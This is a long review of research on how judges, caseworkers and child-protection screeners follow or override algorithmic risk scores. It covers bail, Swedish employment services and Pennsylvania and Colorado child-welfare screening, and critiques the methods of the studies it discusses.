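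*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024), a report from the research institute RAND, compares judges by how often they follow recommendations to release defendants. About 15% of judges follow them less than 40% of the time, and 22% follow them more than 70% of the time. Judges who depart from them often do so because they penalise a criminal record or a serious charge more heavily than the tool does.

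Judges who often follow the recommendation release more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom follow it. Rearrest rates do not differ between defendants assigned to the two groups, and racial gaps in detention are smaller where judges follow the recommendation more. RAND concludes that if the reluctant judges followed it more often, they could release more people and narrow the racial gaps without affecting public safety.

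That conclusion assumes that reluctant judges would get the same results as their colleagues if they followed the tool as often. A judge's area, earlier occupation and age help predict how often the judge follows the tool, but half of the variation is not explained by anything the researchers observed, so the groups may differ in other ways that matter. The result agrees with one from the mid-Atlantic city, where judges who released a larger share of defendants had no higher misconduct rate among those they released. But judges there who often overrode the tool were not consistently the weaker ones. RAND looked only at recommendations to release, where overriding more means jailing more people.

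### Dane County: advice that changed decisions but not outcomes

In the Dane County trial, which did not depend on comparing different judges, decisions moved towards the recommendation when it was shown. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report the subsequent outcomes in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, using cases from mid-2017 to the end of 2019.

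The effect on decisions was clearest for defendants with high scores. Among those who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new arrest, the court released 45% without a deposit when it had the recommendation and 58% when it did not. Most of that drop was matched by a rise in cash bail of $500 or less. But 28% of defendants were rearrested in cases with the recommendation and 27% in cases without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The researchers also found no significant effect on missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

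They offer two tentative explanations. First, the scores did not separate people well in Dane County, where defendants with high and low scores missed court at fairly similar rates. Second, cash bail seemed to do little, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would misbehave if released without a deposit but not if given cash bail. If the recommendation changed around 6 decisions in 100, and 5% of the people affected respond to bail, it would alter the behaviour of about 3 people in 1,000. A trial of this size could not detect an effect that small.

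In the latest journal article on the trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) again found that seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. They also found that following the formula in every case would have produced more errors than the judge made, mainly through unnecessary cash bail. Leaving the decisions to a large language model would also have produced more errors than the judge made. They used interim data from 1,891 cases and present the results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final analysis.

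This result does not necessarily contradict the finding that an algorithm beat nine judges in ten, because the two studies covered different tools and courts and made different comparisons. Angelova and colleagues had the algorithm release the same share of defendants as each judge did. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the Dane County formula without such an adjustment. It recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge deciding alone set it in 25%.

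A formula can make more errors simply because it selects more people for cash bail. Suppose 27 in 100 defendants would be rearrested if released, and a formula selects 11 extra people for cash bail at random. About 3 of the 11 would have been rearrested and 8 would not, so the formula avoids 3 errors and makes 8 new ones. Some of the poor results from the county's formula may therefore come from where the county set the threshold rather than from how well the scores rank people.

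Dane County decided to provide the assessment for all eligible defendants in custody before any of these results were available. Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, announced that the county would do so from January 3, 2020, four years before the summary of the final report.

A sister trial in four Utah counties used the same risk scores but turned them into recommendations with a local formula. The judges there were harsher than the formula. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) report in *Triage Score* that judges set cash bail against a recommendation to release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the assessment and 46.1% when they did. Without the assessment, 14.0% of people given cash bail against the recommendation were rearrested within two years, compared with 9.8% of those for whom the judge and the formula both favoured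 release. The judges may have spotted real risks that the formula missed, but cash bail may itself have changed people's behaviour, so the raw rates can't show whether the overrides were right.

### Swedish job-centre staff

Sweden's public employment service uses an algorithm to predict whether an unemployed person will find work without help within six months. It recommends that people with good prospects search on their own, and that the rest join a programme such as job coaching, vocational training or language classes. A caseworker sees the recommendation but not the underlying score, and decides after a remote meeting.

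Jobseekers book a time slot and get whichever caseworker the office assigns to it. This let Rambjer (2025), in *Prediction versus Discretion*, apply the method Angelova and colleagues developed for bail. Caseworkers overrode the recommendation in 13.5% of 130,705 decisions from 2022. As in the two courts, they overrode the heavier recommendation far more often than the lighter one.

| | Overrides of the lighter recommendation | Overrides of the heavier recommendation | All | Staff compared with the aid alone |
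|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-Atlantic bail judges | 12% | 54% | 18% | 90% of judges did worse |
| Dane County, recommendation shown | 11% | 48% | 25% | The judge made fewer errors |
| Swedish caseworkers | 9% | 54% | 13.5% | 80% of caseworkers did worse |

The pattern of overrides is much the same in all three places, but the verdict on their quality is not.

The Swedish result is based on the employment rate of people whom caseworkers left to search for work alone, which should be high if caseworkers are good at spotting who needs no help. With the same share of people left to search alone, the rate was 1.3 percentage points lower under the caseworkers' choices than under the algorithm's, but about 0.5 points higher than under random selection.

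Rambjer then tested whether overrides affected employment across all jobseekers, including those in programmes. Caseworkers who override often and those who seldom do see similar jobseekers, so a difference in the jobseekers' later employment should come from the overrides. Going from no overrides to the average rate lowered full-time employment after six months by 1.4 percentage points. After twelve months the estimated fall was about half as large and no longer statistically significant, but cumulative earnings were still about 3% lower.

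Caseworkers put more people into programmes than the algorithm recommended, and programmes can delay employment because people search less for work while attending them. Rambjer found that most of the six-month fall came from which people the caseworkers chose, and only a minority from the extra placements.

The study may have misclassified some overrides, because the agency did not record every final decision and Rambjer had to infer many of them from whether the person started a programme within three months. If a caseworker sent someone to training but the person found a job before it began, the case could be counted as an override in favour of searching alone. Such mistakes would tend to make those overrides look better than they were.

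For one type of programme, job-search assistance, caseworkers had to record why they departed from the recommendation. When they recorded that the person had a high chance of finding work, employment was 6.8 points above the benchmark for random selection. When they recorded that the person had declined the programme, employment was 32 points below it. An override rate counts both kinds of case equally, but only the first is based on a prediction that an audit can check against employment.

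Caseworkers who did better than the algorithm had no more experience and no higher pay than the others. Unlike the stronger bail judges, they overrode the algorithm somewhat less often than their colleagues.

### Aims that the algorithm does not score

An override that looks like a bad prediction may be a reasonable decision made for another purpose. A bail judge might care more about violence than about missed court dates, or might try to keep parents out of jail. If so, someone comparing misconduct rates would mistake the judge's different aim for a lack of skill.

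Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in the city they studied allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also repeated the analysis with each type of misconduct weighted by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The judges who predicted better also tended to have smaller racial gaps in release among people of equal risk, so the weaker judges were not giving up accuracy for racial fairness. In every group they examined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm.

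These checks make the objection less likely to explain the result, but they can't test for aims that court records don't capture. The researchers accept that a judge with such an aim would still fall short of the legal standard, though not necessarily because the judge predicts poorly.

The objection is stronger in Sweden, because the employment service is officially meant both to help the people most at risk of long-term unemployment and to raise overall employment. The algorithm ranks people only by their chance of finding work without help. A caseworker might rightly give a training place to someone with fair prospects who would gain a lot from it, ahead of someone with poor prospects whom it would not help, but Rambjer's first test would count that as a mistake.

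Rambjer answers with the second test, which is whether total employment rose, as it should have if caseworkers were directing places to the people who benefit most. It fell in the first six months. Rambjer suggests that caseworkers may be trying to choose those people but predicting badly who they are. But the data end after about a year, and training may take longer to raise employment.

Caseworkers did narrow the gap in programme placement between immigrants and natives. The algorithm recommended programmes for 16% of immigrants and 7% of natives. By Rambjer's measure, this difference was larger than their job prospects justified. Caseworkers placed 15% of immigrants and 13% of natives, narrowing the gap almost entirely by sending more natives to programmes. Their overrides lowered natives' employment and had no detectable effect on immigrants'. Whether the narrower gap was worth the lost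 employment depends on how much the agency values equal access.

Imai and colleagues raise a similar problem for bail. A risk score predicts what a person will do if released without conditions, not whether cash bail would change that. Some people will be rearrested either way, and cash bail may make things worse for others. A judge who declines to set cash bail for such a person is overriding the score for a good reason. Rambjer argues that bail is the simpler case, because jail physically prevents misconduct and so prevents the most misconduct when the riskiest people are jailed. That is true of detention, but not of cash bail that a defendant can pay.

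### When there is nothing to override

Angelova and colleagues warn that their method is hard to apply to sentencing, where the law lets judges pursue several aims at once. A more basic problem with Pennsylvania's sentencing tool is that it estimates the risk that a convicted person will reoffend but does not recommend a sentence. For people at the low and high ends of the scale, it recommends that the judge obtain more information, usually a pre-sentence report on the person's background.

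The philosopher Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool. Some called it useless or a waste of time. Pruss traces this partly to poor communication with judges and to changes the state's sentencing commission had made after years of opposition. Counties' existing habits about when to order a pre-sentence report also mattered.

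Those habits would make an override rate meaningless. Suppose judges in one county order a report in every case, judges in another almost never do, and none of them looks at the tool. Whenever the tool recommends a report, the first county would always appear to comply and the second would almost always appear to override it, yet switching the tool off would change nothing in either county. Comparing the sentence with the risk level would be no better, because the tool did not recommend a sentence.

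## A child-protection score that could be shown only in the morning

Like Pennsylvania's sentencing tool, the child-protection score that Haim and Vaithianathan studied predicts a risk without recommending a decision. Evaluators therefore can't count how often staff override it and have to compare what staff do with and without the score. A technical limit in the county's case-management system seemed to make that comparison possible by accident. From December 16, 2021, the system could display the score to teams that met in the morning but not to those that met in the afternoon.

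### Fifteen minutes for each report

A hotline supervisor sends emergencies straight to a caseworker or the police and handles about a quarter of calls without a team. Most other reports go to a team of one lead supervisor and up to three caseworkers, who have about 15 minutes for each report. On busy days, the supervisor decides some alone. Staff sign up for screening duty several times a month, so their experience of it varies.

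The team reads the hotline's notes, looks up earlier reports and court records, and then takes no action, orders an informal assessment, or opens a formal investigation. A formal investigation may put someone on a state register and bar them from certain jobs. "Screening in" a report means choosing either an assessment or an investigation.

The tool predicts whether the authorities will remove the child from home within two years, and sorts its scores into five coloured bands from green to red. It bases the prediction mostly on the family's past contact with child protection. By design it does not use the new report, so a first report of a serious injury may get a low score. The county told supervisors to treat the score as one more piece of information.

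The researchers do not explain the technical limit, but the Colorado county in *Better Together?* had a similar problem. Its score depended on an overnight transfer of records that began at about 5 p.m., so reports that arrived later had no score when a team met the next morning. A similar delay would also explain why reports that came in and went to a team on the same day had no score. If that was the cause, morning and afternoon teams were handling reports made at different times of day, often by different kinds of people.

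### The estimated effects

Haim and Vaithianathan, whose research centre develops scores of this type, used 129,479 records from October 2020 to September 2023. Each record is one child on one report. Their equation is the usual difference-in-differences regression, with morning teams as the group that got the aid and "Post" marking reports after launch:

$$Y = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{Morning} + \beta_2\,\text{Post} + \beta_3\,(\text{Morning} \times \text{Post}) + X\gamma + \delta + \tau + \varepsilon$$

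Here $\beta_1$ is the usual gap between morning and afternoon, and $\beta_3$ is again the effect of availability. The added terms adjust for the child and the report ($X$), the lead supervisor ($\delta$) and the date ($\tau$), and $\varepsilon$ covers everything else.

In about 22,800 records that identify the supervisor, reports were 3.6 percentage points less likely to be screened in when the score was available, compared with 47.3% otherwise. Adding up the coefficients from the version with all the adjustments gives these changes by risk band:

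| Risk band | Screened in | Formal investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | −3.7 points | +1.2 points |
| Low | −4.0 | +2.5 |
| Medium | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| High | +4.8 | +7.1 |
| Very high | +1.6 | +3.0 |

The researchers report in their abstract that access to the score reduced screening-in for low-risk reports, had no effect on higher-risk ones, and moved cases towards informal assessment. The table supports only the first finding, and weakly, since the fall of 3.7 points has a standard error of 2.3. The clearest result is an 8.5-point rise in screening-in for the high-risk band relative to the very-low-risk band (standard error 3.2). Informal assessments fell in every band.

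The paper is also inconsistent about low-risk reports. One sentence attributes the overall fall to "increasing screening rates for very low and low risk referrals", which would have produced a rise. In a chart of the effects by band, the title refers to screening rates but the note refers to screening out, which is the opposite. The regression tables and the abstract both indicate a fall, so the sentence is probably a slip.

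The researchers also compared reports just above and below each colour boundary, where the predicted risk is almost the same. Crossing from orange to red raised both screening-in and formal investigations, perhaps because teams took red as a recommendation. Crossing from very low to low risk unexpectedly reduced screening-in, and the other boundaries made little difference.

### The missing half of the comparison

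A difference-in-differences estimate needs the gap between morning and afternoon outcomes before the score was introduced. The county's timestamps were too unreliable to show which session handled each report in that period, so the gap cannot be calculated.

After launch, morning teams screened in 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, a gap of 11 points. The gap before launch is unknown. If it was 15 points, the score lowered the morning rate by 4 points; if it was 5, the score raised the rate by 6. Both estimates assume that the two rates would have changed by the same amount without the score, which can't be checked.

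The equation has the same problem. When Morning is known only for reports after launch, it equals Morning × Post in every labelled record, so no regression can separate $\beta_1$ from $\beta_3$. The published regression tables have one term for the score's availability and none for morning sessions. The researchers write in their discussion that the timestamps made a difference-in-differences estimator "impossible to implement".

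Adjusting for supervisors and dates helps account for stricter supervisors and unusual weeks, but it can't remove differences between reports that arrive at different hours. The average score was 11 in both the morning and afternoon sessions, but medical staff made 15% of the morning reports and 18% of the afternoon ones, and there were other small differences. The estimates are best read as adjusted comparisons between reports with and without the score, rather than as a natural experiment with a known starting point.

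Haim and Vaithianathan add that the effects were concentrated in the first months and then faded, but none of their tables reports the effect by period. Use of the score rose over the same time. They suggest that staff may have learned from the score or begun to ignore it, or that its predictions may have become less accurate. If staff applied in the afternoon what they had learned from the score in the morning, the gap between sessions would shrink even though the score's influence had spread.

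### Cases where staff looked at the score

In a sample of 12,243 records from after the launch, teams used the score in 4,424, or 36%. Only the 5,864 morning records could have had a score, so teams used it in about three quarters of those.

Authorities removed 0.36% of the children from home within 75 days where teams used the score, and 0.13% where they did not. The researchers describe this as a small but significant rise in removals and the main trade-off of introducing the tool. But the percentages represent only about 16 removals in one group and 10 in the other, and siblings count separately. More than 80% of the records in the "not used" group came from afternoon sessions, and in the rest the team had a score but did not use it. Teams may have looked at the score more often when a case worried them, so the comparison can't show that the score caused any removals.

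Later reports about the same children are also hard to interpret. In this sample, 56% of children whose teams used the score had another report within 720 days, compared with 51% of children whose teams did not. In a larger sample, using the score was associated with a repeat-report rate 3.2 percentage points lower. But the records end 624 days after launch, so no child whose team saw a score could have been followed for the full 720 days. If the larger sample includes children from before the launch, they had more time to be reported again, which would make the score look better than it was.

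### A randomised trial in Colorado

The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills avoided most of these problems by randomly assigning which families got a score. Their trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in a large Colorado county, using a score of the same design. Teams of about five looked up every family in the tool, which displayed a score only for families assigned to get one. Families reported again kept their original assignment, so children in the comparison group did not receive a score later in the trial.

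The analysis covers 4,681 children from about 2,800 households, roughly two thirds of those randomised. Grimon and Mills left out children for several reasons, such as having a sibling already in the trial. The county's technical partner also overwrote some assignments by mistake, and the researchers dropped the affected children. A later error by the partner gave larger sibling groups without a listed mother a higher chance of getting the score, so the researchers adjusted for group size. The two groups were similar on the characteristics the researchers checked.

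The researchers measured harm starting 30 days after the first report, using statewide hospital records, which largely avoid the problem of selective outcomes. Children in the comparison group averaged 0.166 injury-related hospital visits. Offering the team the score lowered this by 0.034, or 21% (p = 0.068). An index of six kinds of visit that can indicate abuse or neglect fell by 0.05 standard deviations (p = 0.046).

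This is the most direct evidence so far that a decision aid in use helped the people it was meant to help, but it isn't strong. The researchers chose the six outcomes in advance but not the method of combining them. Counting each relevant visit once gives a fall of 13% (p = 0.10). The estimated fall in injuries has also changed from the 29% reported in the first version of *Better Together?*. One check supports the result. For 11% of the children assigned a score, the team tried to view the score but could not, and those children did no better than the comparison group.

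### Better choices without following the score

Teams investigated about 30% of children whether or not they had the score, and having it did not make them more likely to investigate high-scoring children. An auditor looking only at decisions and scores would have concluded that the tool had no effect.

But the teams did choose different children to investigate, and they seem to have missed fewer children in danger when they had the score. The children they decided not to investigate had 0.06 standard deviations less harm afterwards when the team had the score (p < 0.1). Among the children they did investigate, caseworkers found an injury in about 11% with the score and 6% without it.

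The teams' notes give some idea of how this happened. Teams that saw the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words about timing, such as "prior" or "new". Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, which left more attention for what had changed. Almost all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes. The researchers can't rule out that seeing any number reminded teams to consider the family's history.

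Haim and Vaithianathan found that the score predicted removals better than screeners' decisions did, and they suggest that counties could screen in high-scoring reports by default unless the team gives a reason not to. In the Colorado trial, children who scored 20 but were not investigated had harm almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams lacked the score, compared with 0.1 when teams had it. Teams with the score were therefore already finding many of the children such a rule is meant to catch. Other high-scoring children may gain little from another visit, since 30% of those with the top score had been investigated in the previous year.

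*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a second randomised trial, covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors use a score to decide which cases need closer scrutiny. Supervisors who could see the score moved their decisions towards it, whereas the Colorado teams improved their choices without doing so. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, changed little for the others, and reduced later reports of maltreatment.

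The Colorado trial can't show whether the score helps when staff are overloaded because it excluded reports sent to overflow groups, which did not use the tool. An earlier draft included 544 children from those reports and found that the score made teams slightly less likely to investigate high-risk cases. That result disappeared once the researchers excluded those children from the analysis.

### Racial and other disparities

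Among children with below-median scores, Black children in the comparison group were about 43 percentage points more likely than others to be investigated. With the score, the gap was about 2 points. But the trial included only 170 Black children, and as few as 23 in some of the groups used for this estimate. The reduction is statistically significant in the main analysis but not in the one the researchers registered beforehand, which uses the full 1-to-20 score.

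Gaps in hospital-recorded harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income also narrowed by 55% to 82%, but each change could be due to chance. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to a software problem.

Grimon and Mills also simulated what would happen if the county simply investigated the highest-scoring 30% of children. The county would have investigated more Hispanic and low-income children than the teams did, with no sign of a larger reduction in harm for them.

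### What teams said when they saw a score

Notes record only part of a discussion. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 screening meetings, video-recorded in Douglas County, Colorado, soon after the county introduced a similar score. The meetings covered 207 reports, some of which went to teams with access to the score. Teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each report, including about three on the family's history and less than three on their initial deliberation.

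Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but ignored those in the middle. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another found middling scores useless because the team had to either investigate or not. Caseworkers accepted a score without question when it matched their view and usually explained it away when it didn't, for example by pointing out that it relied on old history or missed a recent divorce.

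Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. A score of 16 led one team to take unexplained cuts more seriously, and a score of 20 led another to alert the colleagues already handling the family's case. Both changes created more work, so these hurried teams were not simply using the score to close cases. Across the reports, the score had no significant association with the decision (p = 0.72), though the Colorado trial shows that a score can matter without such an association. The caseworkers also knew researchers were recording them, which may have made them more careful to justify their decisions.

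When teams saw the score may explain part of the difference between the two Colorado counties. In Douglas County, teams were supposed to look at it only after reaching an initial view, and they then mostly defended that view. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, teams saw the score after hearing the report but before deliberating, when it could still affect which questions they asked. No study has yet randomised this timing in a working child-protection office, and the counties differed in other ways, including how long staff had been using the tool.

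## Child-protection screening in Pennsylvania: faulty scores and heavy caseloads

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, launched the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, describe it as the first automated risk model to assist child-protection decisions. The county attached recommendations to the highest and lowest scores, whereas the teams in Colorado and the western county decided for themselves how to act on a score. A fault gave staff many wrong scores in the early months, so the county's records offer some evidence on whether people follow an aid when it is wrong. Later records cover years in which the agency's caseload rose and fell.

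### Defaults at both ends of the scale

Pennsylvania law requires an investigation of every report alleging abuse as the statute defines it. Most reports allege neglect instead, and the county can choose which of these to investigate. A call screener takes the report, consults county records on the family and runs the tool. The screener then recommends whether to screen the report in (send it for investigation), and a supervisor decides. Allegheny's tool, like the western county's, predicts removal from home within two years on a scale from 1 to 20. It uses the highest score of any child in the household.

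Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) describes the rules then in force:

| Score and children | What the screener sees | Default decision |
|---|---|---|
| 18–20, with at least one child under 16 | "High-risk protocol", no number | Investigate |
| 1–12, with all children aged 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol", no number | Do not investigate |
| All other reports | The score | None |

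Supervisors can override a default if they document the override, according to *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, an undated manuscript about what is almost certainly the same office. The low-risk protocol began only in November 2018, and the county has since loosened its cut-offs.

Supervisors often override the high-risk default. In the tool's early period, they turned away between a quarter and a third of the reports that the rules marked for investigation, depending on the study. But the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cites interviews in which some screeners felt pressure to follow the tool or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing.

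Investigators never see the score, so their findings are a fairer check on the screening decision than they would be if a high score had made them more suspicious.

### Wrong scores on the screen

The scores were faulty because some of the database queries that fed the tool wrongly returned zero for facts about a family, including its past contact with child protection. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that staff saw with those the tool should have produced.

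*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2022), a second paper by the same researchers, gives a fuller count. Of 10,946 discretionary reports between August 2016 and December 2017, 5,836 had scores that were too low, 2,652 had scores that were too high, and only 2,458 had correct scores. Most errors were small, and only about 10% exceeded five points. But even a small error could remove the "mandatory" flag that marked the highest-risk reports at the time. Of the 2,849 reports that should have carried the flag, 1,958 appeared without it, while only 41 other reports carried it wrongly.

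Staff did not simply follow the displayed score. Among reports displayed at 11 to 15, De-Arteaga and colleagues found that staff investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher than the one shown, and around 30% of the rest. The extra investigations look justified, because investigators opened a case for more than half of the under-scored families they visited in that band, compared with 15% of the others.

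Staff also seemed to resist wrong flags. They investigated 66% of all flagged reports but 57% of those flagged by mistake. The second group had only about 41 reports, so chance could easily produce a nine-point gap.

### Did staff notice the errors?

Allegheny County Department of Human Services takes these results as evidence that its staff use the tool without relying on it too much. The results do rule out staff blindly following the scores, but they don't show that anyone noticed a wrong one. Screeners could have produced the same pattern without ever looking at the tool. If they investigated 60% of high-risk families and 30% of moderate-risk ones based on the files alone, they would still investigate 60% of the high-risk families that the fault had moved into the 11-to-15 band.

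Staff were probably not ignoring the tool completely, because their decisions changed when it arrived. Fogliato and colleagues report that the share of reports investigated rose from 65% to 77% among those that deserved a flag and fell from 61% to 49% among the rest. But staff investigated reports that deserved a flag at about the same rate whether or not the flag appeared. The researchers note that most of these reports still displayed fairly high scores, and suggest that the tool may have drawn attention to family history in general.

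The errors were also not random, since the researchers could partly predict their size from the features of a case. Even among reports with the same correct score, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high when the displayed score was too low. Once investigated, those families had about 2.8 times the odds of receiving services or having an old case reopened. They were evidently in more trouble than the correct score indicated, so staff had reasons to investigate them other than spotting a mistake. Some of the difference between the displayed and correct scores arose because records changed after the call, for example when someone else became the alleged perpetrator. The "correct" score therefore includes a little information that screeners could not have had, though the researchers expect this to matter less than the faulty queries.

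There is weak evidence of automation bias in the wrongly flagged reports. Their odds of being investigated were about 2.4 times those of correctly scored, unflagged reports with the same true risk (p = 0.02, above the researchers' significance threshold of 0.01). When staff did investigate them, the families seemed less likely to need services. This is compatible with the gap between 57% and 66%, because staff may have overridden wrong flags somewhat more often than right ones and still have investigated families they would otherwise have left alone. The comparison with unflagged reports is the better measure of deference, but it is based on the same 41 reports.

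### What else staff could see

Screeners had the information from the call itself, and they could open the county's record system, which still held the correct history when the tool was reading zeros. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed and were used to interpreting those records. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that access to this information and experience both helped, and they also mention having time to inspect the records. They question whether staff hired after the launch would do as well.

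The tool did not show the reasons for its score or the facts behind it. If it had listed those facts, a screener might have seen "no earlier reports" for a family with a long file, and staff might have found the fault sooner. Or the screener might have trusted the list and never opened the file. The study can't be used to tell which would have happened, because every screener saw the same display.

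When staff investigated a family whose displayed score was too low, their decision differed from the score because of errors in the tool's inputs. A monitoring team could have found these errors by comparing each score's inputs with the source records.

### Racial gaps after the tool arrived

Rittenhouse and colleagues conducted the largest study of race in Allegheny, using 79,725 discretionary reports from January 2010 to September 2019. Two of the three researchers built the tool under contract with the county. Before the tool, staff were 10.9 percentage points more likely to investigate a report involving a Black child than one involving only white children. After the tool's launch, this gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31%. Among similar reports with the same risk score, the gap started at 6.4 points and narrowed by 3.1. The largest change was among reports with scores of 18 to 20, where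 the gap started at 9.2 points and narrowed by 6.0.

These difference-in-differences estimates measure only whether the tool affected the two groups differently, because both groups got it. The county investigates all abuse reports, so they can't serve as an outside comparison for screening, but they can for removals from home. With that comparison, the racial gap in removals within three months fell by 1.7 points, a drop of about half, though the result is significant only at the 10% level.

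The overall screening gap fell sharply in the year of the launch, then partly rebounded. Among the highest scores, where the default usually applied, the gap stayed smaller. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the default accounted for much of the reduction. In Kentucky, by contrast, judges responded unevenly to a recommendation, which widened the racial gap. Allegheny's screeners all work in one central office, which may have made their response more consistent. Differences between individual screeners in how they treated Black and white families shrank after the launch.

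Fogliato and colleagues studied the same tool and found no significant effect on racial gaps. Before the launch, staff investigated 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of other reports. Afterward they investigated 62% and 53%, so the raw gap stayed at nine points. The two papers disagree less than this suggests. In one version of Fogliato and colleagues' regression, the gap for correctly scored reports without a flag narrowed by 3.3 points, the same as the later paper's overall estimate, but with a standard error of 3.8. Their data covered three years, compared with almost ten in the later paper, and could not reliably detect a change of that size.

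The county's 2024 review put the reduction among the highest-risk reports at 83%, based on an earlier draft by Rittenhouse and colleagues. The estimate in the published version is lower, at 65%. The randomised trial in Northampton County offers some independent support, since Baron and colleagues found no evidence that a score widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes.

A narrower gap could mean that staff overlooked more Black children in danger. To check, Rittenhouse and colleagues counted screened-out reports after which the authorities removed a child within six months. These fell from 1.50% to 1.17% of reports involving white children and from 3.02% to 2.70% of those involving Black children. The improvement came from high-risk reports, as the default was designed to achieve. This is a simple before-and-after comparison, because there is no control group of screened-out abuse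 reports.

### When open cases pile up

Each investigation occupies staff later in the process, but the tool does not account for whether they are available. *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Load on Child Welfare Screening* (Tang, Jiang and colleagues, January 2024) examined how screening changes with the agency's workload. A later version, *Human-Artificial Intelligence Teaming and Effects of System Workload*, omits the researchers' names for peer review and describes its partner as a child-welfare organisation in a northeastern US county. The partner appears to be Allegheny County's agency, because the manuscript cites Allegheny's own documents for the partner's practice and two of the researchers named on the earlier version work for the county.

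The later version measures workload mainly by the number of cases and investigations open across the whole agency on a given day, adjusting for the number of staff. Between January 2017 and November 2022, open cases ranged from 1,637 to 2,129. This measure reflects congestion after screening, not how rushed the screeners were, since those on duty received fewer than three reports each on an average day. The study therefore tests something different from laboratory experiments that give people less time for each decision.

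In 40,647 discretionary reports, staff screened in fewer when the agency had more open cases. An additional 100 open cases was associated with about a quarter lower odds of investigation. For a report with the average 48% chance of investigation, that is a drop to about 41%.

The researchers also found that 36% of decisions departed from the score. They counted a score of 15 or more as advice to investigate and anything lower as advice not to. They chose this cut-off themselves, and the county gives no such advice about most middling scores. The median score is 15, so a one-point difference among the middling scores can determine whether a decision counts as a departure. Caseworkers ignored middling scores in the meetings that Eiermann and colleagues studied. The 36% is therefore not an override rate. Under this definition, staff who ignored the score entirely would depart from it in about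 half of all reports, because they investigate about half.

### Does the curve turn back up?

Both versions report a U-shaped relationship, with departures most common when caseloads are low or high. The researchers explain that staff accept more low-risk reports when the agency has room and turn away more high-risk reports when it is full.

They tested this with a regression containing the caseload and its square. With $L$ as the number of open cases in tens, the relevant part of the later result is

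$$\log\text{-odds of departure} = -0.128\,L + 0.0003\,L^2 + \dots$$

A curve of this form stops falling and starts to rise at

$$L^{*} = \frac{0.128}{2 \times 0.0003} \approx 213$$

or about 2,130 open cases. The highest number observed was 2,129. Taken at face value, then, departures became steadily rarer as the caseload rose, and the data contain no rising arm.

The turning point calculated from the printed coefficients is also unreliable, because the table gives the second coefficient to only one significant figure. A printed 0.0003 could be anything from 0.00025 to 0.00035, and the turning point changes a lot across that range.

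| | January 2024 version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Reports analysed | 64,870 | 40,647 |
| Coefficients on caseload and its square | −0.050 and 0.0001 | −0.128 and 0.0003 |
| Turning point as printed | 2,500 cases | about 2,130 cases |
| Turning point allowed by rounding | about 1,670 to 5,000 | about 1,830 to 2,560 |

There would be a real U if the curve turned at 1,830 cases, since the average caseload was 1,898, but not if it turned at 2,560. The statistically significant squared term shows only that the line bends. The range of caseloads also needs checking, because the same table gives a median of 1,028, which is below the minimum. More decimal places, or a simple chart of departures at each level of caseload, would show whether there is a U. No later version with those figures appears to be public.

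The earlier version has somewhat better evidence for a U-shaped relationship with a different measure, the number of reports per screener that day. Its printed coefficients imply a turning point at about 2.4 reports, well within the observed range of 1 to 5.5. But the later version does not repeat that test, and it finds no straight-line relationship between departures and the number of reports arriving each day.

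Even if the U-shaped pattern were well established, it would not show that staff trusted the score less. An office that ranked families exactly as the tool does and investigated as many as it could would produce the same pattern. It might investigate everyone scoring 12 or more in quiet months, 15 or more in ordinary months, and 18 or more in busy months. Measured against a fixed cut-off of 15, its departures from the tool would be high in quiet and busy months and zero in ordinary ones. To separate the effect of capacity from disagreement with the tool, researchers would have to compare staff with the tool at the same investigation rate, as Angelova and colleagues did for bail judges.

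The link between caseload and screening may also have other causes. Caseloads change slowly, so the study largely compares one period with another, and its data span the pandemic and several revisions of the tool and its protocols. The researchers adjust for the year and month, the type of allegation and many other factors. Tang and colleagues also planned to use gaps between the scheduled and actual number of screeners on a shift, which often arise from sudden illness. These gaps would come close to the random staff shortages needed to isolate the effect of pressure on screeners, but the later version of the study does not report the result.

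### Rationing or missed children

Staff may turn away more high-risk reports when the agency is full. The researchers regard this as a strength of human judgement, since the tool does not take capacity into account. When investigators are stretched, an extra case may delay help for a child in greater danger, so screeners may be right to turn away the reports that worry them least. The manuscript also suggests adjusting the protocols' cut-offs as the caseload changes.

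The paper's evidence that congestion does harm is weak. Investigations took longer when more were open, but doubling the number open would lengthen each one by only about 6%, and that estimate is significant only at the 10% level. A short delay might be worth accepting to visit more families who score 18 or above.

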